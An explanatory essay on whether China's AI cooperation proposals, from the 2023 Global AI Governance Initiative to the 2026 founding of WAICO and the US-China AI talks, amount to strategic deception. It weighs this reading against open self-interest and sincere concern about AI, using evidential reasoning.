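# Claims that China's calls for AI cooperation are strategic deception

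## China's AI cooperation proposals and what it would mean for them to be deceptive

Since October 2023 the Chinese government has made a series of proposals for international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI). The first was a short statement of principles. The latest, in July 2026, produced a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. American and Chinese officials have also held intermittent talks about the dangers of AI, especially in weapons. Some commentators and officials in the United States and allied countries regard China's proposals and its part in these talks as strategic deception, a show of goodwill that hides a bid for dominance. Others think China's leaders want roughly what they ask for, either because it would benefit China or because AI worries them.

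Whether China's AI cooperation proposals are deceptive is a narrower question than whether the United States should cooperate with China on AI. Governments make useful agreements with rivals they distrust, and an honest offer can still be a bad deal. Judging the claim of deception starts with what Chinese leaders have proposed in their own texts.

### The proposals

Chinese President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations sent the initiative to the Secretary-General in the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

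The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven recommendations in general terms. The safety recommendations are that governments should test AI systems according to their level of risk, developers should make them explainable and traceable, and AI should always remain under human control. The ministry also urges major powers to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI. To protect sovereignty, it recommends that companies selling AI abroad obey local law and that nobody use AI to manipulate opinion or meddle in another country's affairs. In the sharpest passage, the ministry says every country, whatever its social system, should have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It named no country, but the US Commerce Department had tightened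 its controls on exports of advanced chips to China the day before Xi Jinping announced the Initiative. The Initiative also supports UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It contains no deadlines, sums of money or means of checking compliance.

The next proposal grew out of a July 2024 UN General Assembly resolution on "capacity-building", which means helping countries acquire the skills, data and equipment to use AI. The resolution covers only civilian AI. That September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, told a UN meeting that 143 states had co-sponsored the resolution and announced a Chinese plan to help carry it out. The blog post *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) reproduces the plan's full text. It has five goals (infrastructure, industrial uses, training, data and safety)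 and ten actions. Eight of the ten begin with "China is ready to", followed by offers such as joint laboratories, with no amounts or dates. In the only action with a number, the government would hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. On safety, the Chinese government backed common risk-assessment standards under the UN and offered to share its methods of testing and certifying AI systems.

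China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI action plan. More than half of the Chinese plan's thirteen points deal with growth, including data centres, electricity, industrial uses, data sets and open-source software. The tenth point, on safety, proposes risk tests, tiered rules, sharing information about threats, and emergency arrangements. Elsewhere the plan suggests that countries recognise one another's safety assessments, and it supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. It also calls for an open flow of technology, but only of "non-sensitive" resources, and does not specify who decides what is sensitive.

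On the same day, Premier Li Qiang, who heads the Chinese government, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to Cao's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) in the state newspaper China Daily. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year later, on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia and, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. No G7 country or European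 Union member signed, as a commentary in The Business Times, *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, points out. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

Xi (2026) opened the conference the day after the signing with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. Much of it repeated earlier themes: he praised open source, asked for a central role for the UN and criticised "overstretching the national security concept", again without naming the United States. His concrete promises were to developing countries, and included 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings including the African Union and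 the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. Xi also spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. She was writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. She adds that it remains unclear whether Chinese leaders use the phrase as AI safety researchers do, to mean that a system might act against its makers' intentions.

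Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed the WAICO agreement on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry briefing cited in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). The Russian government's decree adopting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official warned against "unilateral coercive measures", according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The Chinese ministry had used the same words in 2023.

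### The talks between the United States and China

The United States is not a member of WAICO and deals with China on AI directly. Officials from the two governments first met about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden, and issued no joint statement. The American side said afterwards that it had raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side said that it had objected to American restrictions. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The affirmation covered only that decision, and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

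Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, met Xi in May 2026. Two months later, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the same DigiChina collection that the bilateral AI dialogue was still taking shape.

Since autumn 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, including today's systems. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Trump suggested the new name at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026).

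Trump and Xi met again a few days after that speech. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and that, according to the White House, they also agreed on the new name. Axios (September 2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, described a channel for AI incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government's statement, covered in The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026), called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is small, but the two governments had already published different versions of what they had agreed.

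The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026 left it unclear what Xi had promised about military AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders were conspicuously warm but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The same article gives Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep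 AI under human control. Xinhua's version is about AI in general, while the statement about military decisions comes from an American official in an interview, who did not specify which actions are "major". If a Chinese commander later hands some decision to a machine, people could dispute whether Xi had promised otherwise.

Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. The American government will therefore talk to China about particular dangers but rejects the UN-centred system that Xi has been proposing since 2023.

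### What would count as deception

To deceive someone is to try to give them a false belief, whether or not the attempt succeeds. In this dispute, the false belief has to be about China's aims. Chinese leaders are being deceptive if they use their AI proposals to try to make others think that China wants something it does not want, or lacks an aim that it has. They could do this without saying anything false, by choosing true statements that lead others to the wrong conclusion.

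Chinese leaders would clearly be deceiving American planners if they endorsed human control of military AI to get the planners to hold back, while intending all along to field weapons that pick their own targets. The planners would falsely believe that China meant to hold back too, and the leaders would have spoken in order to produce that belief.

Much ordinary diplomacy resembles deception but falls short of it. In Shanghai, Xi urged openness and open source but did not mention that China may restrict access to its open-source models, a possibility Arcesati notes from media reports. All governments use this kind of selective emphasis, and the omission is deceptive only if Xi intended his listeners to conclude that China would never restrict access. Self-serving advocacy is even further from deception. When the Chinese government condemns "unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain,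 it is asking for chips that the United States will not let Chinese companies buy. Anyone who follows the news can see that China would gain if others agreed, so its interest gives nobody a false belief.

People often take a promise's disappointing result as proof that it was dishonest from the start. The 2024 plan's offer to build joint laboratories is vague, since it gives no number, place or date. It commits China to little, and a listener who expects ten laboratories from it has mostly misled himself. Such vagueness can suit a deceiver, because nobody can catch him breaking the promise, but it suits a cautious or underfunded ministry just as well. The promise of 5,000 training places is specific enough to be broken. Suppose Chinese officials mean to provide them all, but a budget crisis in 2029 ends the programme halfway. They would have broken their word, and developing countries could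 fairly complain, but nobody would have lied in 2026. Whether a promise is deceptive depends on the speaker's intention when making it, which is also what outsiders find hardest to observe.

The claim that China is being deceptive about AI also can't be tested until it specifies whose intention is at issue and who was meant to believe what. A diplomat may believe in a proposal that the leaders above him see only as a means to an end, or the reverse, so the charge has to concern the people who approve the policy. The intended audience matters too. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, observes that policymakers in Washington are not the target audience for much of Xi's speech, which he addressed to the many countries without advanced AI companies of their own. The claim that Xi was lulling the Americans requires different evidence from the claim that he was luring African governments into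 dependence on Chinese technology.

### Three readings and a rule of evidence

The deception reading, held by a number of American and allied commentators and officials, is that Chinese leaders make cooperative statements about AI to mislead others about China's aims. The self-interest reading is that they want what they propose because it serves China's power, markets and access to technology. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, for example, sees WAICO as a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese AI. The real-concern reading is that at least part of the Chinese leadership fears harm from AI and wants cooperation to reduce it.

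The last two readings are compatible, since a government can fear an accident and also want to sell its products. People most often confuse the deception reading with the self-interest reading. Both imply that China gains from its proposals, so showing that it gains cannot settle which is right. They differ on whether Chinese leaders are trying to mislead anyone about those gains. Mixed cases are also possible, since a leader might sincerely fear runaway AI and still lie about his army's plans for AI.

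An observation supports a reading only if it is more likely under that reading than under its rivals, a rule that probability theory formalises. Xi demanded in Shanghai that AI always stay under human control. A leader who feared AI would say this, but so would one who wanted foreign customers to trust Chinese products or one who hoped to put American planners off their guard. The statement is about equally likely under all three readings, so it favours none of them.

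No G7 country was among WAICO's first signatories, and what that shows about China's motives depends on the reason. If Chinese diplomats had kept those countries out, that would be some evidence against real concern about advanced AI, because the strongest AI companies outside China are in the United States, and a government that feared the technology would want the American government to take part. If the G7 governments chose to stay away, their absence is better evidence about them than about Chinese motives.

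People who are already convinced that China is deceiving others often treat every promise it keeps as cover and every promise it breaks as proof. By the same rule, if both outcomes fit that reading equally well, neither supports it. The lack of an incriminating memo can't count in favour of deception either, since a careful deceiver might leave none and an honest government would have none to leave. A real memo would be strong evidence of deception, for instance one in which Party officials told diplomats to talk about safety so that American companies would slow down, because honest advocates would have little reason to write it. It would be evidence of real concern if Chinese regulators held back a profitable domestic model on safety grounds and did not publicise the decision abroad, because an insincere government would have had no reason to give up the profit.

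## The case that the proposals are deceptive

The American politicians and commentators who suspect China of deception over AI infer it from China's motives, conduct and political system rather than from leaked documents. In its strongest form, their argument is that China's leaders want to overtake the United States in AI, but export controls keep the best chips out of their reach, so the easiest way to catch up is to get the United States to slow down. On this view, they talk of safety and shared benefits, feed Americans' fear of the technology, offer agreements that nobody can check, and send respected professors abroad to plead for restraint. Meanwhile, Chinese companies build as fast as they can, and the United States loses its lead before Americans understand what has happened.

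The case combines four claims: that China hides its ambition until it is strong, that it promotes fear so that America slows down, that it would sign an agreement and cheat, and that its experts abroad work for the Party. Most people who argue the case make only one or two of these claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false. For example, China might honestly want an agreement and still run anonymous accounts that stir up anger about American data centres.

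### Hidden ambition

Claims that China conceals its aims predate the debate about AI. Michael Pillsbury and Rush Doshi, two Americans who have written books on Chinese strategy, argue that Beijing deliberately played down its ambitions while it was weak.

*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, a Los Angeles Times article published the week before Xi's September 2026 trip, says that China publicly emphasizes using AI across its economy over research on the most powerful models, which lets its diplomats blame the United States for the most dangerous advances. But American officials have found evidence that groups linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the best American models. According to the article, this suggests that "behind the rhetoric" China wants similar capabilities.

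Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House of Representatives' select committee on China in April 2026 that a Chinese Communist Party "desperate to usurp American leadership" had emboldened Chinese companies and state-backed operatives to take American AI by increasingly aggressive methods. One of these is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another.

The proposals are deceptive only if Chinese leaders want more than they admit and describe a smaller aim to foreigners to make them believe it. Copying American models is evidence that somebody in China wants what those models can do. It is weaker evidence about the leadership, because a company that only wanted a better product to sell would also copy the market leader. It is almost no evidence about why Chinese diplomats talk as they do.

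China is also open about its general ambition in AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The government describes the AI-driven digital revolution as a historic opportunity for the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", according to LeidenAsiaCentre (2025), a Dutch research centre. "Rejuvenation" is the Party's word for restoring China's wealth and strength under Party rule.

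Anyone who claims that China is hiding something therefore has to identify something more specific than ambition. It could be a state programme to match the most powerful American systems while Chinese diplomats deny any interest in them. It could also be plans to use AI in war that contradict what Xi tells foreign leaders. Either would mislead foreign governments about China's aims.

### Fear as a weapon

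In September 2026 Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". She also wrote that China's leaders are "actively working to exploit Americans' fears" about AI, according to The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* Only the second statement accuses China of deliberate action. President Trump has made both kinds of claim. That month he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, the Los Angeles Times reported, and he has also accused China of fuelling the opposition.

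Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, gives a fuller version of this argument in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (1 May 2026). "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe. Leamer says Beijing is "telling its citizens to build, telling ours to stop". He points out that several Chinese state outlets have warned English-speaking readers that data centres use too much energy and push up electricity bills. Meanwhile, Chinese local governments cut electricity bills by up to half for AI data centres that use Chinese chips.

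This contrast is Leamer's best evidence. An editor who sincerely thought data centres harmful would presumably warn Chinese readers too, and Leamer's case would be stronger if he had shown that the same outlets do not. Even then, the articles would probably have appeared whether or not anyone in Beijing had a plan to slow American AI, because Chinese state newspapers cover most of America's problems, and rising electricity bills are a real one.

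Michael Rosen's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, published on 4 July 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, also accuses China of acting covertly. Rosen cites OpenAI's finding that users in China ran apparent covert influence operations, one of which posted against data centres, though he concedes that it had little effect. He says left-wing lawmakers help Chinese propagandists, but calls that help "unwitting". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* makes the most sweeping accusation, that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against data centres through Senator Bernie Sanders. Showing that a sitting senator is an instrument of a foreign government would take evidence of contact or direction.

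A Chinese account that poses as an American one deceives its readers about who is writing. The claim that China's proposals are deceptive is about what its leaders want when they propose cooperation. Connecting the two would require showing that Xi's warnings about AI belong to the same effort. Neither Leamer nor Rosen tries to show this or mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative or any other Chinese proposal.

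Some official Chinese statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing wants to frighten Americans about AI. China's 2025 Action Plan promotes data centres, which a government trying to frighten people away from them would be unlikely to do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. If Beijing wanted to frighten Americans, it had good reason to praise him. Instead the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). This reaction is only modest evidence, because Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China, and officials in Beijing would have attacked him for that alone.

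Another Chinese statement fits the claim of deception better. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to state media, wrote that substantive talks could start only after the United States had shown that safety rules bind its own companies. Someone hoping that the Americans would restrict themselves first would write this, but so would someone in a country that is behind and fears that the rules will fall on it alone. Chinese leaders make Cammack's accusation in reverse. According to The Week, they see American talk of safety rules as a way to slow China down so that the United States can build a monopoly.

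Some of the people who make this accusation also have an interest in it. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily, cites a Wired investigation which reported that Leamer's group has links to a political fund backed by technology investors and had influencers paid to present Chinese AI as a threat. People's Daily has its own interest in repeating this. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that American technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018. None of this shows that Leamer is wrong or insincere. Xi also gains if people believe him, and that doesn't show whether he is sincere either.

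### Signing and cheating

David Sacks, the White House's AI "czar" until May 2026, now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In September he told Fox News that he opposed a deal with China to restrain AI because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. The line plays on "trust, but verify", President Reagan's motto for nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but from above, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a shopping site. Sacks concluded that the United States should not "hand the whole ball game to China".

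The fear is that China would sign an agreement it already meant to break, American monitors would fail to notice, and the United States would keep its side and fall behind. Sacks's argument is about the difficulty of monitoring, and outsiders would find it equally hard to confirm that an honest Chinese government was complying. Showing that the signature was deceptive would require evidence that Chinese leaders intended to cheat when they signed.

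Sacks has also said things that point away from deception. He told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing down its most advanced AI. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, published the same month, he said it was "pretty clear they're not going to stop". If Chinese officials refuse openly, they are not misleading Americans on that point. In May he had been friendlier to negotiation, saying in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* that it was "worthwhile to explore having those conversations". He counted the 2024 understanding on AI and nuclear weapons as a success. Sacks distrusts the Chinese government, but he has not claimed that its offers to talk are a trick.

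People who expect China to cheat usually infer its intent from its record, such as its earlier promises on commercial hacking and the South China Sea, and from the theft of American technology. They don't think either rules out an agreement. Mark Beall (2025) told the House select committee that it was a "dereliction of duty" to let Chinese military researchers buy, steal and download American technology, and he wanted the United States to dominate AI. In the same testimony, he held up the superpowers' retreat from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis as an example to follow. President Kennedy made a deal with the Soviet Union in that crisis even though it had lied about putting missiles in Cuba.

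Compliance with the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November 2026 is hard to check, because an outside observer can rarely tell whether a person or a program chose a target. That makes cheating easier for a government that wants to cheat, but it does not show whether China wants to.

### Experts abroad

At the end of April 2026, two Chinese specialists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined Senator Sanders at a public discussion of AI's dangers on Capitol Hill. Leamer called them "CCP-affiliated academics". Joe Grogan, who advised Trump on domestic policy in 2019 and 2020, called them "top Chinese AI officials" in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* and linked them to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Grogan also notes that Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing and Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

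Xue also chairs a national committee on AI governance, so Grogan is right that Xue has an official role. But professors in many countries advise their governments and still give their own opinions. To show that the two men deceived their audience, Grogan would need evidence that officials had told them what to say, or that they had hidden a connection their listeners would have wanted to know about. He gives no evidence of instructions, and Xue's post is public.

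A subtler version of the claim, which is harder to dismiss, is that the authorities let only experts with convenient views travel. Each expert could then be sincere, and foreign audiences would still get a false picture of what Chinese specialists think. The charge of deception would be against the officials who chose the speakers. Testing this would mean finding out who did not get permission to go, or who lost a post after saying something different.

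### Accusations of other kinds

Many hostile texts about Chinese AI accuse China of something other than making deceptive proposals. *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), published by The Free Press and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, accuses Beijing of stealing intellectual property, subsidising its own producers, shutting out foreign competitors and flooding world markets. A government could do all of this and still sincerely want WAICO to succeed, if only because WAICO might help it find customers.

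The Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank, has the National Review commentary *Don't Let China Determine the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on its website. The commentary covers surveillance, military use of AI and the collection of foreigners' data. It describes the Chinese spy balloon and worries about Chinese-made port cranes as breaking news, so it dates from early 2023, months before China made its first proposal. It can support a general distrust of the Party, but it can't be a judgement of proposals that had not yet been made.

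Hearings of the House Select Committee on the CCP have mostly been about the U.S. winning. The transcript of the 2025 hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* opens with the chairman, John Moolenaar, asking who will lead the future of AI.

Writers who do discuss the proposals often describe them as self-interested without calling them deceptive. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, calls Xi's emphasis on cooperation and openness "somewhat self-serving". A Business Times commentary on WAICO's "real purpose" argues that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority. China could seek that influence openly, so the argument does not depend on deception.

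Other writers argue only that American hesitation would help China. Lilla Nora Kiss of the National Association of Scholars called such hesitation "a strategic advantage for China" in June 2026, and Elliot Leavy (2026) made a similar claim in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. China could benefit in this way without deceiving anyone. American voters may also have their own reasons for hesitating about AI. In September the Washington Examiner's *Blaming China won’t save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* (2026) noted that supermajorities of both parties oppose data centres.

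Two sceptics of cooperation make their case without alleging deceit. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that the Party would dislike an AI it could not control, but he told the Los Angeles Times that it would still be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution. Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), argues that if the United States slows down, it must make sure that China does too, which a careful negotiator would ask even of an honest rival.

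### Why the reading appeals

One sensible reason for the suspicion is that the Party controls what people in China can say about AI in public. Yaqiu Wang (2026), writing for the legal and security site Lawfare, attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to "control, not consent". The Human Rights Foundation (2026) likewise warns against mistaking a lack of visible opposition for agreement, since the authorities have silenced independent journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who challenged the harms of AI. Trump exaggerated this in November when he said China has "no guardrails" except that "whatever President Xi says goes". China has complex rules on the use of AI, as AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) pointed out.

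If a ministry, a state newspaper and a professor all say that China wants safe AI, central control over their messages makes this closer to one piece of evidence than three. But a government that honestly feared AI would also coordinate its message, so the coordination itself does not make deception more likely.

The Party is also open about wanting to influence foreign opinion. It has a department for united-front work, which tries to win over, guide or neutralise people outside the Party, at home and abroad. Its officials speak of acquiring "discourse power", the ability to set the terms and rules of international debate. It is reasonable to suspect that speeches about AI serve this purpose. Still, a government can gain discourse power by saying things it believes, and other governments also pay people to make their policies look good.

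Distrust can also reinforce itself. According to a paper published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, even well-intentioned proposals can look like competitive moves in the present climate. A Chinese university has an interest in making that argument, but the logic is sound. If American officials would suspect an honest offer as readily as a dishonest one, their suspicion is weak evidence of deception.

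Many people, though, care most about the consequences of being wrong. Vice President JD Vance has worried that if America pauses to focus on safety, "we" might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a Homeland Security News Wire critique of the idea of an AI race. If that is the danger, waiting for proof of deception seems reckless.

This is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence about what Chinese leaders intend. Suppose the United States would lose 19 times as much by trusting a deceptive China as by rebuffing an honest one. If the probability of deception is *p*, the expected loss is 19 × *p* from trusting and 1 − *p* from rebuffing, so trusting is the worse choice whenever *p* is above 5 per cent. An official who puts the chance of deception at 10 per cent should therefore refuse to rely on China's word, while still saying, if asked,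 that China is probably not deceiving him.

The figure of 19 is invented, and a different one would move the threshold. If rebuffing an honest China led to an accident that cooperation would have prevented, that mistake might do as much harm as trusting a deceptive China, and caution would be the better choice only if deception was more likely than not. In both cases the official's estimate would still be 10 per cent, because how much he stands to lose does not affect what Xi intends.

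## Two other readings: open self-interest and real concern about AI

Many critics of the Chinese government distrust it but still believe that it wants what it proposes. They think Xi wants chips, customers, support at the UN and a role in writing technical rules, and that he asks for most of these in public. Other observers, several of them Chinese, think that officials in Beijing also act out of fear of AI.

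### What China stands to gain

The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies, so China's government has an obvious reason to ask other countries to keep technology moving across borders. The Strategist quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says that China wants foreign models, chips, talent and research because "that is what it needs at this stage". On this reading, Xi's complaint about "overstretching the national security concept" is a request to loosen American export controls. The Strategist calls the complaint brazen because Beijing itself uses national security to control data and rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Even if the complaint is hypocritical, Xi may mean it, since he can want American chips and still want to keep control of Chinese minerals.

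China would also gain by helping to write the rules. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Arindrajit Basu (2026) compares China's AI diplomacy with American policy on the early internet. In the 1990s the United States promoted an open, lightly regulated internet, which suited its values and its companies. China had to accept those rules abroad while it built a censored network at home. Basu thinks Beijing now wants AI rules that suit its own system, with the state in charge and individual rights second. He regards this ambition as normal for a leading power, though he does not treat the two sets of rules as equally good.

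He also describes how China pursues it. China and Zambia jointly chair a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that promotes AI training for developing countries. Basu expects China to use WAICO to settle common positions among its members and then take them to the UN. China's seminars and cooperation centres also spread Chinese technology, and a Chinese language model might censor talk of the right to protest wherever people use it. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, makes a similar point in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak research centre. He argues that international bodies matter partly because they train officials and set technical standards, which gradually become normal practice.

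Commercial interest supports the same reading. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model just before the July 2026 conference in Shanghai. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download and modify it, and it costs much less to run than the leading American models. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that good models and diplomacy reinforce each other. China's bid to lead on rules would persuade few governments without models that people want to use. Popular models such as the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, which has been downloaded nearly a billion times, make that bid more credible.

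Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, writes in the CEIAS collection that China wants to make open-weight models the world's default and so erode its American rivals' market share and prices. She adds that nobody can charge much for a model anyone can run, and that Chinese AI companies remain poor investments despite their technical success. If she is right, the strategy is more likely to bring China influence than profit.

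Chinese officials have been open about much of this self-interest. In a 2019 plan, Shanghai's city government listed the World AI Conference among platforms that would help "organize and gather global innovation resources", according to Lea Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. On the day 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked the foreign ministry about claims that China was using the conference to win support in the Global South (loosely, developing countries) and gain dominance in AI. The ministry published the question in English in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026). The reporter was presumably inviting a denial, but a government that needed to hide these motives would be unlikely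 to publish the accusation on its own website.

China may not get the influence it wants. Two months before the signing, Basu found that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's vision. According to The Strategist, China and Russia proposed a treaty in 2008 against weapons in space and revised it in 2014, but few countries supported it. Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly formalizes work that China already does with individual countries.

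The self-interest reading has its own weakness because it can explain almost anything. Any proposal a government makes probably brings it some benefit, if only a good reputation. The reading is worth holding only if some evidence would count against it. One example would be a major concession that brought China little in return, such as letting foreign inspectors into its data centres without asking for the same access abroad. China's published proposals contain no such offer, and their promises mostly create goodwill or customers.

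### Cooperation as a way to catch up

A more specific version of the self-interest reading is that China calls for cooperation because it is behind. Its largest disadvantage is in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, a September 2026 Economist article in the Hindustan Times, puts China's compute at about one-seventh of America's. Anthropic also claims a "substantial lead in compute" for democracies, though it wants the American government to protect that lead and so has a reason to stress it. Estimates of the gap are rough because smuggled chips and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad are hard to count. The gap in results is smaller than the gap in compute. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two American models.

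A country that is behind can catch up by speeding up or by getting the leader to slow down. China is open about wanting to speed up, and asks for chips and open technology at nearly every opportunity. It is less clear whether China would gain from a slowdown, because that depends on the terms.

Suppose American companies have 70 units of compute and Chinese companies have 10. If both countries agreed to a cap of 10, the American lead would vanish and China would give up nothing. If both halved their compute, they would have 35 and 5. The United States would still have seven times as much, and China would be further from building what it wanted. A freeze on new models would also keep the leader ahead. A Chinese government that mainly wanted to catch up would therefore like a common cap and dislike equal cuts or a freeze.

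In September 2026, American AI companies gave Beijing something close to a test of this. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety and speed, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to the New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days.

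Amodei did not offer China a slowdown on equal terms. He wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of foreign data centres. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summed up this part of the plan as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

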